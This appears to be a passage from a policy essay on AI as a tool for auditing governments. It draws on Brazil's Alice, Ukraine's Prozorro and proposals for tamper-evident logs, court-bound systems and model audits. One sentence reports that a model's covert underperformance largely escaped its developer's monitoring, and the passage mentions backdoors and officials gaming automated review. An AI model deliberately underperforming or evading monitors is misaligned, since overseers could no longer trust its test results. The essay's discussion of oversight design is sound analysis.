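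TCU's *ALICE 360 V2* (2025) describes a newer tool that uses language models to compare an item's price with prices in similar purchases. In a pilot, auditors in one department finished four investigations in three hours, the time one used to take, and inspectors in the state of Mato Grosso do Sul confirmed cases of overpricing. The presentation reports a success rate of 70–75% and calls this the best balance of cost and accuracy. Poor scans seem a simpler explanation for the rate, since the presentation reports the same rate for the step that reads the documents.

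At the end of 2024, the CGU's version of Alice had 891 users. Of these, 85.8% worked for the executive and 0.2%, or about two people, worked for the legislature. Even counting the audit court's separate version, Alice mostly helps the executive check itself.

### Ukraine's open contracts

Ukraine publishes its tenders and contracts on a system called Prozorro, so outsiders can look for fraud without a ministry's permission. In 2018, the government's State Audit Service began automatically checking tenders against 35 risk indicators. *The potential use of AI in public procurement processes in CEE*, a review by the law firm CMS, reports that fraudsters easily adapted to these indicators. In a test that year, a system that learned from examples identified 26% more tenders with an unfairly chosen winner.

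Buyers often did not fully comply when auditors found violations. Transparency International Ukraine's *Auditors verify fewer than 2% of tenders in Prozorro* reported that auditors found violations in 92% of the tenders they checked between September 2018 and December 2019. In 61% of cases, the buyers ignored the auditors' demands or met only some of them.

Ukraine's auditors monitored nearly 11,000 purchases in 2025, but they can't monitor defence framework agreements or purchases through Prozorro's online catalogue. Together these make up 12.4% of the total by value, according to Transparency International Ukraine's *Public procurement 2025*. The auditors' use of risk indicators has also been erratic. The same organisation's *Public procurement without the hype* shows that the indicators prompted about 1% of monitoring in October, 61% in December and 21% by April 2025.

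Transparency International Ukraine, an anti-corruption group, also investigates purchases itself, using a public analysis tool. Its *Annual report 2025* (2026) credits this work with saving UAH 1.1 billion (about $26 million) and prompting 14 criminal cases. In one case, the cost estimate for a school shelter in Kyiv listed cable clips at 500 times the market price. The buyer ignored the group until the ombudsman intervened, then cut the contract by UAH 16 million. These are the group's own figures, but the shelter case shows that open data can help reduce overspending when someone has the time to read it and an official body to turn to. Few groups have the time, and this one got 96% of its income from grants, many of them from foreign governments.

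### Citizens, lawmakers, judges and reporters

Estonia lets citizens do some of the auditing through a log on the state's web portal, which shows them which public bodies have looked up their records. They can then complain about a lookup that has no obvious reason. The log covers only the databases that have joined, and the state can hide some lookups, such as those in criminal investigations. It works best when officials look up one person at a time. If an AI system read everyone's records every night, each citizen would see the same entry, and none could tell whom the system had singled out.

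Legislatures have adopted AI mainly for drafting and consultation. Schneier and Sanders report that by the end of 2024, a fifth of staff in US state legislatures said they used it. The Scottish Parliament is funding an open tool for public deliberation. The French government built the model that helps parliament consider amendments, which is awkward if members come to rely on it. Schneier and Sanders give no example of a legislature using AI to obtain a document from a ministry or to stop a programme.

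In 2024 the US appeals judge Kevin Newsom began asking AI models what ordinary words in statutes mean. This may give a judge a useful second opinion on language, but it doesn't show what an agency did. And in October 2025 two federal judges acknowledged that their staff had used AI on rulings that the judges later withdrew because of errors.

AI helps reporters most once they have obtained government records. Two non-profit newsrooms in Chicago used machine learning to search thousands of police misconduct records for complaints about missing-person cases, and the resulting series won a Pulitzer Prize in 2024.

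### Five designs for government AI

All these tools need something to examine, so O'Keefe and colleagues ask how Congress could shape the government's own AI systems. They present possible designs as open research questions, and each has a weakness that a determined executive could exploit.

Engineers can already build logs that nobody can secretly alter. Software computes a short fingerprint from each entry and the previous entry's fingerprint. If someone edits an old entry, its fingerprint changes, and so does every later one. A court or GAO that received the latest fingerprint every day could detect tampering without seeing the entries. An agency could adopt such a log by itself, but binding an unwilling agency would take a statute, which would need the president's signature or enough votes to override a veto. Officials could avoid the log by working outside it. It would not have recorded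 DOGE's Signal messages about the humanities grants, or anything that Treasury staff showed a DOGE employee on their own screens.

With automatic reports, a committee would learn without asking that the benefits agency had changed its system's instructions. O'Keefe and colleagues also ask whether a system could alert Congress to wrongdoing or answer subpoenas by itself. Congress would have to require this by law, and presidents would probably claim that some of the material is privileged. Officials could also bury an important change among thousands of trivial ones, or a committee chair from the president's party could leave the reports unread. Sending them to the minority and to GAO as well would make them harder to ignore.

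A system built to obey court orders might stop cutting off payments as soon as it received an order signed by a judge. That would work for an order such as "stop all terminations", but the agency's lawyers would have to interpret most orders. They could say that an order doesn't cover a particular group, as the government said of the planes already on their way to El Salvador. Officials could also move the work to another system or do it by hand. A pause that only the court could lift would be harder to evade, but Congress, the courts and the company that builds the system would have to agree to it, and it would need protection against forged orders.

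Independent auditors could test a model before and after an agency starts using it, for example by changing one word in a case file to see whether the answer changes. They could also look for backdoors, which are hidden triggers that make a model misbehave. The developer would have to give them access to the model, and the agency would have to share its instructions. But the agency can change those instructions the day after the audit. OpenAI's own monitoring also mostly missed GPT-6 Astra's covert underperformance, so a model can pass a test it should fail.

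Congress could also require its approval before an agency deploys any AI system. Since *Chadha*, one house can't do this alone, so each approval would need a new law or a condition in a spending bill. Agencies already list 445 high-impact uses of AI, and Congress usually passes only a few hundred laws in two years, so it could realistically approve only a few categories, such as systems that select people for arrest or stop their benefits. An agency could get around this by buying a general-purpose assistant and telling it to do the forbidden task.

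### Can the executive stay ahead?

The executive will probably always have better tools than its auditors, because it has more money, can buy without first persuading 535 members of Congress, and controls the data. But auditors don't need to match it. Checking a decision can take much less work than making it, and public bodies can share what they build. Brazil's audit court, TCU, says it has transferred the source code of its chatbot more than 136 times, including to foreign auditors. The executive's control of the data is the more serious problem. Prozorro largely avoids it by publishing contracts by default, but governments can't publish benefit claims or tax returns in the same way. Auditors would need a legal right to those records and a court willing to enforce it quickly.

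The executive can also repeal or reinterpret safeguards it wrote. After the Trump administration narrowed the definition of high-impact AI, 32 uses lost the label. Statutes are harder to change, but a government with a loyal majority can still do it. In July 2025 Ukraine's parliament passed a law that took away the independence of the country's anti-corruption investigators and prosecutors. Parliament restored their independence nine days later, after street protests and pressure from the European Union. Transparency International Ukraine had given the media more than 60 comments on what the law would do. A statutory safeguard therefore helps partly because repealing it attracts attention.

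### When the next government inherits the system

Peterson (2026), in *AI Governance under Political Turnover*, objects that good safeguards can also help a bad government. To use AI lawfully, an agency has to turn broad legal principles into stable tests that its decisions either pass or fail. These tests make plain violations easier to catch, but a later government inherits them, and its officials can revise an abusive order until it passes. Peterson's model implies that, beyond some point, standardising the tests further helps those officials more than it helps the people watching them.

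Suppose each version of an abusive order has a 5% chance of passing an automated review, independently of the others. An official who can submit 50 versions has a 92% chance of getting at least one through. The same arithmetic made fifty independent officials hard to get past, but here it helps the executive. If the official can submit only three versions, the chance falls to 14%.

Peterson's argument relies on a mathematical model without data on real governments, and officials have always been able to look for a lawyer who will approve what they want to do. But consulting lawyers takes time, and they may tell others what they were asked. Fraudsters in Ukraine also did learn to get around a fixed set of indicators. Transparency International Ukraine's tool now shows which indicators led auditors to start monitoring a purchase, which helps the public check the auditors but can also help dishonest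 buyers learn what to avoid.

Peterson still sees a role for records and review. He suggests limiting how many versions officials can submit, keeping the reviewers separate from the people who carry out the policy, and making it possible to reverse a contested decision quickly. He expects the danger to be smaller where AI only advises. Random audits would also help, because an agency can publish how it draws the sample without revealing which cases it will pick.

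### Choosing which friction to keep

A limit on submissions is deliberate administrative friction. O'Keefe and colleagues ask which other kinds of friction are worth keeping once AI makes them unnecessary.

One way to decide which delays AI should remove is to ask how each one helps people outside the agency. The 30-day notice before agencies share records gives people time to object or sue. But a government should let AI eliminate a month-long wait for someone to read a claim, because that delay helps no one.

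Agencies could also make benefits easier to grant than to stop. Software could approve a claim in seconds, since a wrong payment costs the state some money that it can often recover. To stop a payment, the agency could require a named official to sign, give the claimant a reason, and wait 30 days. If the minister tried to cut off a disliked group, the official would be a witness and the claimants would have time to find a lawyer. The drawback is that someone committing fraud would be paid for another month. Medicare could apply the same rule by letting AI approve treatment but not refuse it.

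Another option is to limit how fast a system can act. If the benefits system could stop payments to no more than 500 people a day, cutting off a million people would take five and a half years, and courts would have time to act. But a disliked group of 800 could still lose their payments in two days, so a speed limit can't replace the signature and the wait. It would also obstruct a government carrying out a law that abolished the benefit, unless the legislature could lift the limit in the same law.

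Some friction in government is valuable because it means more people know what the government is doing. In the earlier example, cutting the number of people who knew about an illegal programme from 100 to five lowered the chance of exposure from about 63% to 5%. If the agency also had to show every change in its system's instructions to 30 career officials, each as likely to speak up as the original five, the chance would rise to about 30%. These officials wouldn't need the power to block changes, so an elected government could still carry out its policy without their consent. But they would need protection from dismissal, and many of the officials best placed to read such instructions lost that protection in 2026.
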